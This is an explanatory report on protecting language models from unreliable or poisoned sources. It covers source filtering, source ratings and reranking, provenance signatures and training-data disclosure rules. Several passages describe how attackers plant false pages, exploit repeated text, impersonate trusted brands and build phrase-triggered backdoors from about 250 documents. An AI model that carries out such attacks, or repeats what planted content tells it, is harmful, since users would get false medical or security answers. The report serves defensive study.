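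Curated collections are limited by their size. Even after deduplication, Dolma 3's web text came to 36.5 terabytes, more than four times the size of the Common Pile. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* also reports that models trained only on carefully filtered web text outperformed models trained on curated collections, which helps explain why most developers still rely on the web.

Both of these allowlists also select text by copyright status rather than reliability. They can include a medical handbook from 1910, which is in the public domain, and exclude this year's clinical guideline because its publisher reserves all rights. A developer who wanted a reliable corpus would have to assess the reliability of each source separately.

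### China's limit for each source

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, requires developers to assess every source, which can be a domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Before a company collects data from a source, it must check a random sample, and it must not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it must sample the data again, and it must not train on the data if the sample exceeds the same limit.

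The standard builds on TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A draft of the standard in AGORA, a collection of AI policy texts, already had the 5% limit. The GB/T label means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its text, it supports the registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, so companies have a reason to follow it. The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter requirements in a competitive industry.

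The 5% limit covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and "false and harmful information". The standard lists two more risks for specialised services such as medical information, including content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge, but these two do not count towards the limit. A site full of bad medical advice would therefore fail only if the reviewers classed the advice as false and harmful or as a danger to somebody's health.

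The standard doesn't say how many items to sample from each source, and a small sample can miss a problem. If 8% of a site's pages are unacceptable and a company checks 100 pages, it has about an 18% chance of finding five or fewer bad ones and accepting the site. Two independent checks would both miss the problem only about 3% of the time, and the second can also catch pages that changed before collection. Neither check would stop an attacker who adds 200 false pages to a site of 10,000, because that is only 2%. Companies must also filter all their training data. The suggested test is to check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96% must pass.

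A companion standard adopted the same day requires developers to record details such as the source, web address and dataset name, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. The European Union requires a public summary of training data but sets no such limit for each source.

### Telling the model where a text came from

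All these methods decide which text is included in the training data. Models are normally trained on that text without its web addresses, so a hospital's page and an anonymous post both appear as plain text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a method called MeCo, which puts a page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. The model is trained to predict the text but not the domain. The last 10% of training uses text alone, so that the model also works without domains.

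A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7 with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once but saw gains at four model sizes and with three datasets. They conclude that the label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source, since scrambled addresses worked too.

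The label also changes how the finished model behaves. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 with no address in front of the question, 60.9 with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster and 53.6 with that of the message board 4chan. When Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of the ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. Such a model can evidently be influenced by the name of a site that was never in its training data, so a newly registered domain with a respectable-sounding name could influence it too.

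*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested labelling training pages with their web addresses, topics or scores for educational quality, and only the addresses sped up training. A model trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 100 billion. The experiment did not test scores for a source's accuracy, so those might still help. Training with labels can also make a model do worse when a prompt is short and gives it little context, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found using artificial languages.

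Better test scores don't show that a model believes one source more than another. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested directly for this difference in belief in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote statements identifying each alias, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on these statements together with questions and answers about the aliases. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other tag never did.

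In the second stage, the model read statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers to check them against. It later answered questions about these people better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was stronger in larger models. The second stage hadn't rewarded the model for preferring one tag, so it had apparently learned in the first stage to rely more on statements with the reliable tag.

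Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were only mostly right. When the good tag was reliable 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the bad tag. Corrupting a source with a good record could therefore do extra damage. In one test, the model also learned more from a completely new tag than from the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, and the model learned more from the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. All of these experiments used artificial data.

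A test with more realistic documents found little sign of such trust. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on thousands of synthetic articles, reports and other texts that supported a false claim. They then rewrote the texts to credit well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Changing the credited sources made no real difference to how far the model accepted the claim. It mattered more whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly.

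The two findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on many examples in which each tag proved right or wrong. Slocum and colleagues only changed the names inside the texts, and their documents all supported the same claim, so none set a respected source against a dubious one.

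## How do source ratings shape what a model retrieves and believes?

Source labels on training text had small or uncertain effects, but a retrieval system can apply ratings to every page each time somebody asks a question. The system searches for pages, ranks them, and gives the highest-ranked few to the model, which reads them and writes its answer. A developer can use ratings to limit which sites the search returns, to change the ranking, or to tell the model how reliable each page's source is.

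### Filters in current search tools

The developer guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe only filters that either include or exclude a site from search results. OpenAI's lists hold at most 100 domains, too few for the registry of 1,000 medical sites. OpenAI's Agents API, a newer way to build on its models, applies no domain filter unless the developer supplies an allowlist. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* explains how to exclude domains but not how to restrict a search to approved ones. The default limit is 2,000 excluded domains, according to Google Cloud's reference pages. Developers who want an allowlist for Google's Gemini models can use search from another company, Exa, which supports both allowlists and blocklists, according to Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search*.

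Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a finer filter, in which an entry can cover one part of a site, such as example.com/blog. A developer could therefore allow a hospital's patient leaflets without its discussion forum. But Anthropic's separate tool for fetching whole pages matches only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. If a developer reused a blocklist containing hospital.org/forum for that tool, the list would not block the forum.

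These filters treat a site that scores 0.51 the same as one that scores 0.95 once both are on the list. Anthropic lists an address, title, date of last update and encrypted content for each search result, but no reliability rating. Newer versions of the search tool let Claude write code to discard results before reading them, but Anthropic describes this as filtering for relevance.

Filters may also fail to exclude blocked sites. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Another user could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three more runs. This is weak evidence of a fault, but developers can easily check for one because the tool returns every address it consulted.

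Without a list of trusted sources, the quality of the sources a model retrieves depends on the provider. *WildSEEK* (2026) tested three models that newer ones have since replaced. On simple factual questions, 77% of the sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved were highly credible, against 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1. The gaps were smaller on analytical questions. A search system can also become better at finding relevant pages without choosing better publishers. *SourceBench* (2026) found that Gensee's "Deep Search" mode scored high on relevance but did not account for the authority of its sources.

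### Ranking by reliability

A developer who wants to use graded scores has to rank the pages itself. In the supplement example, the hospital's page scored 0.72, which is its similarity to the question (0.80) multiplied by its site score (0.9). If an attacker planted a page with a similarity of 0.92 on a site with a score of 0.3, it would rank first by similarity alone, but its combined score would be 0.276.

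If the registry wrongly rates the planted page's site 0.9 as well, the page scores 0.828 and wins. A rating lower than the hospital's would also be enough, as long as it is above 0.78. The formula's protection therefore depends on how accurately the registry rates its sources. Attackers can write a page to match a question closely, so the rating is their main obstacle.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this multiplication on 120 health documents. They gave each document a weight for its type of source:

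| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

These weights are the researchers' assumptions about health sources. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied similarity by weight and kept the top five. The share of those five that were relevant rose from 0.48 to 0.72. However, the researchers defined relevance by topic, which a document's type of source does not reliably indicate, so the gain may partly reflect how they assembled this small collection.

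The results against planted documents were much weaker. Ten of the 120 documents made false or misleading medical claims, and all ten were honestly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Their average share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 1.6 documents per question to 1.4. The share fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. With only ten questions, the researchers did not test for statistical significance.

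A planted document can outrank honest pages despite its low weight. A user-generated page with a similarity of 0.92 scores 0.368, which beats a news article with a similarity below 0.49. It also beats any honest page of unknown origin, which can score at most 0.35. Reranking can therefore push out honest pages with low ratings and make room for planted ones. The researchers use this to explain why the result got worse on two questions. Planted documents with falsely high labels were even harder to keep out.

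Weights also have less effect when their range is narrow. On four of the questions, the original weights raised the relevant share from 0.50 to 0.80, but weights spanning only 0.25 raised it to 0.55. A registry that gives nearly all its sites similar scores will therefore change the ranking very little.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) adds three signals together instead of multiplying them:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

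Consistency measures how much a document agrees with the others the system retrieved. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers write their pages to maximise it. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35. A fully trusted source label contributes 0.45 on its own, so a document with one always passes. A planted document wrongly given that label would therefore pass even if every other document contradicted it.

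### Scores from agreement between documents

Both methods need somebody to have labelled the source already. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, calculate scores from the documents themselves. They designed AuthRank for reports about hackers and malware, where the information is often too new to check and attackers can easily copy the style of a genuine report. The version they tested works as follows:

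1. A language model compares pairs of documents that are already fairly similar. It gives each pair a number from 0 to 1 for how far the newer document continues the older one's discussion.
2. That number becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older one, as if the newer one had cited it.
3. PageRank turns these links into an authority score for each document.
4. After a set period, time decay reduces the score by 1% of its original value for each further month, so that old reports do not dominate.
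5. The system adds a score for author credibility, which is the average score of the authors' earlier documents, and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

To give the model five passages, the system finds the ten most similar to the question, reorders them by AuthRank alone, and keeps the top five. Jia and colleagues chose this over a weighted sum of similarity and authority because a sum can let authoritative documents displace more relevant ones. The system also gives the model each document's score and instructs it to take the score into account.

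In tests on a public set of questions, with one to five poisoned documents per question, AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so the tests did not cover time decay or author credibility.

They also built a collection of about 300 excerpts on known hacking groups and asked five questions, planting ten false passages for each. The model answered four correctly. One of those four asked which country the group Cozy Bear belongs to. The planted passages named China, but the highest score among them was 0.31, while a Wikipedia passage that named Russia scored 0.92. For the fifth question, the search returned only planted passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer. AuthRank's scores can show that the evidence is poor, but AuthRank can't supply a true document that the search did not find.

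In another test, an attacker published a blog post saying that a web domain intended for a future malware campaign was harmless. The model repeated the claim when run without AuthRank, but replied that it did not know when AuthRank was used and gave the post a score of 0.05. However, a genuine first report from an unknown author would also get a low score, and Jia and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

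AuthRank's main weakness is that its tests assume an attacker who does not know about the scoring. An attacker who knew about it could publish a series of articles that build on one another, much like a link farm, or put a respected author's name on a false report. Jia and colleagues also noticed that the language model sometimes linked genuine documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained correct facts. An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one false claim with accurate information.

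### Do models favour some sources unprompted?

Many systems give the model no scores for its sources, so its answer may depend on how it treats their names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They used facts about fictional people, places and organisations so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. In each test, a model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to say which value was right. Each model saw all 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

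The researchers first recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer when the tables had no sources. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

A model's "preference" for a source here is only a shift in the probability it assigns to an answer. If a model assigned answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when A came from a government agency and B from a social media account, its preference for the agency would be 12 points.

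All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. When both claims had sources, the typical ranking was government agencies first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

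Asking a model which source is more credible is an imperfect way to discover these preferences. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the one it showed when answering questions, but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was available, although nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement.

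These results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that the credited source made no real difference when all the training documents agreed. Earlier research on conflicting documents had mostly varied features other than the source. According to Schuster and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues examined how relevance and style make evidence convincing to models, but not who the evidence came from. A model can ignore signs of credibility in a text's style and still respond to the name of its source.

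### When a less credible source repeats itself

Repetition easily overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| Social media claim | Average change in preference | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
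| One copy that names both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two copies, both from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second account made little difference unless the text appeared twice, and a second copy from the same account worked almost as well as one from another account. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text rather than to a majority of sources. An attacker could exploit this by posting the same text on two pages of poorly rated sites, if both pages reached the model.

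Removing exact copies before the models read them would solve the problem in this experiment, but copies in a real collection may be worded differently, and independent sources may have good reasons to say the same thing. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the model's preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

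All these tests used multiple-choice questions in English, and the models could not reason step by step. The competing claims were also equally plausible, whereas in practice a model might reject an absurd claim whatever its source. Current models, which can reason and search again, may be less easily swayed by a second copy of a claim.

### Later tests with real names and search

Other researchers have since used real names to confirm that a source's name affects how models judge it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with scientific journals and online shops. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and their rankings of sources were similar. Telling the models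 to disregard the source mostly did not work.

Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Others depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its handle on X. Models tended to treat a brand and its web address alike if the two looked similar, and Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit this. A fabricated entry with a familiar-sounding name might therefore get both a high score from a carelessly curated registry and extra weight from the model.

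A respected name can also make a false claim more persuasive. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) attributed claims to sources of increasing prestige, up to the World Health Organization. As the prestige rose, all four models tested moved towards clearly false claims, by 1 to 2 points on the study's scale at the highest level of prestige. When claims were stated in absolute terms, a more prestigious source instead made the models more resistant. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Joswin and colleagues found that accuracy in medicine dropped further under stronger professional authority.

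When a model knows none of the sources, a page's position in the search results can greatly affect its accuracy. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on four small imitation webs with 15,476 articles on 77 invented sites. The models had a search tool and up to 100 rounds to use it. Putting one plausible false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. True claims usually appeared in several articles and the false one in only one, so a model could have found the mistake by comparing sources. But the models rarely searched further when the evidence conflicted, and they remained confident in wrong answers.

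GPT-5 is well behind the current models, which may check more sources. Still, the experiment suggests that ratings can do more good in the ranking, where they can move a false page out of first place, than in a general instruction to be careful. *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers, and its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. That model had to judge the documents for itself, but a good registry could give it information that the pages do not contain, such as who really owns a site or how often it has published false claims.

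## What can a provenance record prove?

With the right cryptography, a provenance record can prove who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the document is true. If the supplement portal signs its page about blood thinners, the signature will be valid even though the advice is still dangerous.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If a registry stores the hash of the hospital's leaflet on the day a reviewer approves it, a developer can recalculate the hash later and check whether the leaflet has changed.

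A hash doesn't show who calculated it, so an attacker can replace both the leaflet and the hash published beside it, and the two will still match. A digital signature solves this with two linked keys. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and everybody else checks the signature with a public key.

RSA, one of the older signature methods, works with very small numbers too. Suppose the hospital's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign a document whose hash is 4, the hospital raises 4 to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

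4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

The signature is 16. A reader raises it to the power of 3, from the public key, and divides by 33 again:

16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

The result matches the document's hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker alters the document and its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone could break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, which reveals the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in practice.

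A valid signature shows only that the signer had the private key. For the question about supplements, that leads to these results:

| What happened | Signature check | Is the page accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters the hospital's page after signing | Fails | No |
| An intruder publishes through the hospital's own signing system | Passes, as the hospital | No |
| The hospital signs an honest mistake | Passes, as the hospital | No |
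| The portal signs its own false page | Passes, as the portal | No |
| A small clinic posts good advice without signing it | Nothing to check | Yes |

### Inside a Content Credential

The best-known system of signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its record is called a Content Credential and travels inside an image, video, audio file or document. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as an example:

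1. The camera writes several assertions, which are statements about the picture. They include details of the camera, a small copy of the image and hashes that tie the record to this particular file.
2. It lists the assertions in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with its private key.
4. It packs everything into a manifest, the full record, and embeds this in the picture file.

A validator, the software that checks credentials, recalculates the hashes and tests the signature. It then uses a certificate to find out whose key made the signature. In the certificate, a company called a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular holder. Secure websites use the same kind of certificate. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, so the validator can follow the signatures back to an authority it already accepts. C2PA keeps a trust list of these authorities.

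When someone combines several pictures, the new credential can include the credentials of the originals. But it usually doesn't include the original pictures, so a later validator can't recalculate their hashes. According to C2PA, the validator has only a record that the editing software checked them at the time. The reliability of a long history therefore depends on every program that contributed to it.

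The signer is normally a camera or a program. To protect privacy, the core standard does not attribute content to people or organisations, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. A registry of medical websites needs that attribution, and the news industry has built an addition to the standard that provides it. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media, keeps a list of verified publishers and their certificates. It has admitted Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, among others.

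A health registry could store certificates in the same way. Someone who cloned the heart charity's website could not then sign pages as the charity. But an invented clinic could sign its own pages, and the registry's staff would still have to check whether the clinic exists.

### The list of accepted signers

C2PA's trust list is itself a registry of trusted sources. An attacker who gets onto it, or deceives someone who is on it, can produce false records that validators accept. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA began with an interim list and froze it on 1 January 2026, though validators may still consult it.

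To get a certificate under the new list, a company has to put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which C2PA describes as an evaluation of the product and its security. However, Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that participants in the first phase only had to assert that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, that certification relied largely on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined how a product worked or read its source code.

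If so, an attacker could submit a product that signs anything it receives. A careless certification authority would be worse, because validators would accept every certificate it issued.

Removing a bad signer is also hard. An authority can revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before it expires, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revocation because the only check it permits is an online query about a particular certificate, which could reveal what somebody is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that downloading a complete list of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the specification forbids it.

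### How Nikon's credentials failed

In late August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The camera would sign the result even if most of it came from an unsigned picture. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended its signing service, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported.

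Horshack then disguised an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane as an ordinary Nikon file, and his camera signed an exact digital copy of it. The camera used its genuine key and nobody altered the file afterwards, but no camera had photographed the scene. Horshack didn't break any cryptographic standards, although C2PA's FAQ says that faking a credential would require breaking current ones.

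Later that month Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes the email, in which Nikon warned that credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers therefore lost that proof for their pictures, as Horshack did. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which deleted the certificate.

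Revocation also had little effect on what people saw. The available validators didn't check for it by default. When Horshack forced a check, his pictures correctly failed. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November, not September, and report that more than six months later Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on a picture forged this way. Another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. A registry has the same problem if it removes a bad site while developers keep using an old copy of the list.

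The same analysis found other weaknesses:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, which is supposed to show when somebody signed a file, without a validator noticing.
- The standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excluded the location data, so the researchers could insert a false location and the signature remained valid.
- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

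C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. These are engineering faults, and better rules could fix most of them.

Even under better rules, signed statements could be false. Microsoft helped found C2PA, and its researchers say that valid provenance does not prove that content is true. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that trust in the content depends on how much the reader trusts the signer. They also consider an ordinary offline camera too insecure for high confidence and want cameras to sign inside a protected part of the hardware. This would make keys harder to steal, but Horshack did not need to steal a key.

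### Why a missing credential proves little

Developers can't yet treat a missing signature as suspicious, because most honest publishers don't sign their work. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a survey of images on news sites, found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images in July 2026, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and four came from IPTC's own website. Thirteen passed validation. Of the other two, one had changed after signing, probably because a web server recompressed it, and one had an expired certificate. More organisations are trying the system, including the British government, which described a trial in Government Communications' *Content Credentials* in October 2026.

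Credentials are also easily lost. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. To recover them, C2PA uses an invisible watermark, or a code computed from the content, that lets a validator find a stored copy of the credential. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how an attacker can also strip a manifest and attach a new one with different assertions.

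Language models learn mostly from text, for which C2PA is least developed. Young and colleagues say its secure records work only for certain kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDF files. The training pipelines described earlier also reduce each page to plain text, which would discard an embedded credential. A developer who wanted to use the credential would have to check it before extracting the text and save the result separately.

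### Records for whole datasets

A developer who downloads a finished dataset needs to know who assembled it, from what and under which conditions. Signatures on individual files don't provide this, so several groups have designed standard forms for describing datasets.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a set of provenance standards with 22 fields in 2024. The work later moved to a committee at OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset in a form that software can read. SPDX began as a format for listing the components of a piece of software, and its version 3.0 added a profile for datasets. The forms overlap, but each has fields that help with different questions:

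| A developer's question | Example of a field |
|---|---|
| Who released the dataset, and who supplied the data? | Issuer and source (Data & Trust Alliance) |
| When and how did somebody produce the data? | Date range and method (Data & Trust Alliance) |
| Are these the files that the publisher described? | SHA-256 hash (Croissant) |
| What did the publisher do to the data? | Preprocessing (SPDX) |
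| What problems does the publisher know about? | Known bias and noise (SPDX) |

A Croissant hash can also reveal that a file has changed since the publisher described it. No field certifies that the statements in a dataset are accurate. SPDX's fields for bias and noise come closest, but the publisher fills them in, and someone who poisoned the dataset would leave them blank.

Croissant has the clearest evidence of adoption, because the dataset-sharing sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. Hugging Face generates Croissant descriptions automatically, so their number is weak evidence of how carefully anyone has documented the data. If the person who uploaded a dataset left the licence blank or chose the wrong one, the description will have the same omission or error.

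### How bad the records were

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, found that such errors were common. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things. For each dataset, they looked for the licence its creators had chosen and compared it with the one shown on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

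The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. By searching papers and project pages, the team reduced the share without a known licence to about 30%. The licences that were listed were often unreliable. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as available for commercial use, but the team could confirm this for only 176. It found that 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use, and it found no licence for the data in the other 164. People who uploaded datasets had often applied the licence for the accompanying code to the data.

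Mahari and colleagues also report that the licences listed by the sites were too permissive in 16% to 29% of cases. These percentages include restricted datasets for which the site left the licence blank.

A licence doesn't show whether a dataset is accurate. But it is one of the easier facts to record, so these results suggest that records of harder facts, such as who wrote the text, may also be unreliable. People also tended to lose track of original sources when they combined and republished datasets. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them, and for 7% of the datasets the source was still only an undisclosed collection of web pages.

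The Initiative later audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, yet more than 80% of the content came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. The final labels had again omitted information about the original sources. Neither audit tested for forgery, and a forger would benefit when missing and mistaken records are normal.

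### What official bodies ask for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partner agencies published joint guidance on securing AI data. They advise developers to choose reliable sources, keep provenance records, check data with hashes in storage and in transit, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. The guidance is voluntary. It does well on the first two questions, who supplied the data and whether it has changed. Developers still need another way to judge whether a source is reliable.

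The European Union and California have binding rules, but these cover what developers tell the public. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies list their main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

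California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds of data, whether any of it is copyrighted, when the developer collected it and whether the developer cleaned it. A developer can comply with far less detail about websites than the EU's template requires.

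Outsiders can use such summaries to see which large sites a developer relied on, but the summaries are much less useful for finding a poisoned page. The EU's list omits up to 90% of the domains, probably including an attacker's new site. Neither law requires a developer to publish hashes of its training files, so a reader can't check a summary against the data.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

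A more ambitious proposal is to record where individual claims come from. Suppose a web page says a supplement is safe with blood thinners and cites a review article, which in turn cites a trial of 12 people paid for by the manufacturer. A credential could show who published the page, but a reader would learn more from a record that traced the claim back to the trial.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines how AI could do this on a large scale. Language models would split documents into single claims and follow the citations behind each one. If a claim had no citation, the models would estimate its likely source. Another program would score each link for reliability, look for groups that cite one another in circles, and allow for conflicts of interest. Public databases would store the results so that other people could endorse or dispute each link. An AI answer without sources would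 count as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to make their systems cite sources.

Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but has several doubts. Language models' errors could accumulate as they trace citations back. A model that followed each link correctly 95% of the time would get all five links in a chain right only 77% of the time. Covering everything would also be expensive. People can largely agree on who cited whom, but how much to trust a source is partly subjective.

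One answer to that last problem is to share only the links between claims and evidence, and let each application judge them. A medical chatbot could then ignore small manufacturer-funded trials, while a tool for historians of medicine could include them. An attacker would have no single official score to manipulate. But each application would need its own defence against fake endorsements, and a group that believed something false could build a large network of claims that supported one another.

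Tracing also can't go further back than the original observation. If the manufacturer invented the trial's 12 patients, the supplement could be dangerous even if every link from the web page to the trial were correct. Signed laboratory instruments might help, as signed cameras are supposed to, though Nikon's experience suggests that attackers would try to feed false data to a genuine instrument.

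Forethought also worries that the system may be useful only once it is very large. Few people would then have a reason to use early versions, and the builders would get little feedback on them. Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful by themselves, such as an index of the claims and evidence in Wikipedia or in scientific papers.

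## How much false material does it take to change a model's answers?

The amount of false material needed depends on what the attacker wants to change. In published experiments, a single planted text was enough to change a retrieval system's answer to one question, and about 250 documents in the training data gave models a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase. In one study, 2,000 false articles modestly changed what a model told all users about vaccines.

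People often confuse these effects. In the supplement example, they would look like this:

- With a backdoor, the model warns users not to take the supplement with a blood thinner, unless the question contains a phrase that the attacker chose.
- With a shifted belief or preference, the model tells all users that the combination is safe, or recommends the portal's brand. "Belief" here means only what the model tends to answer.
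- With a retrieval error, the model would have given the right answer from training, but it reads a false page and repeats the claim. The mistake stops once curators remove the page.

The amount of false material needed for one effect is a poor guide to the amount needed for another. For example, the 250-document result is not evidence that 250 false articles would make a model call the supplement safe.

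### Backdoors from 250 documents

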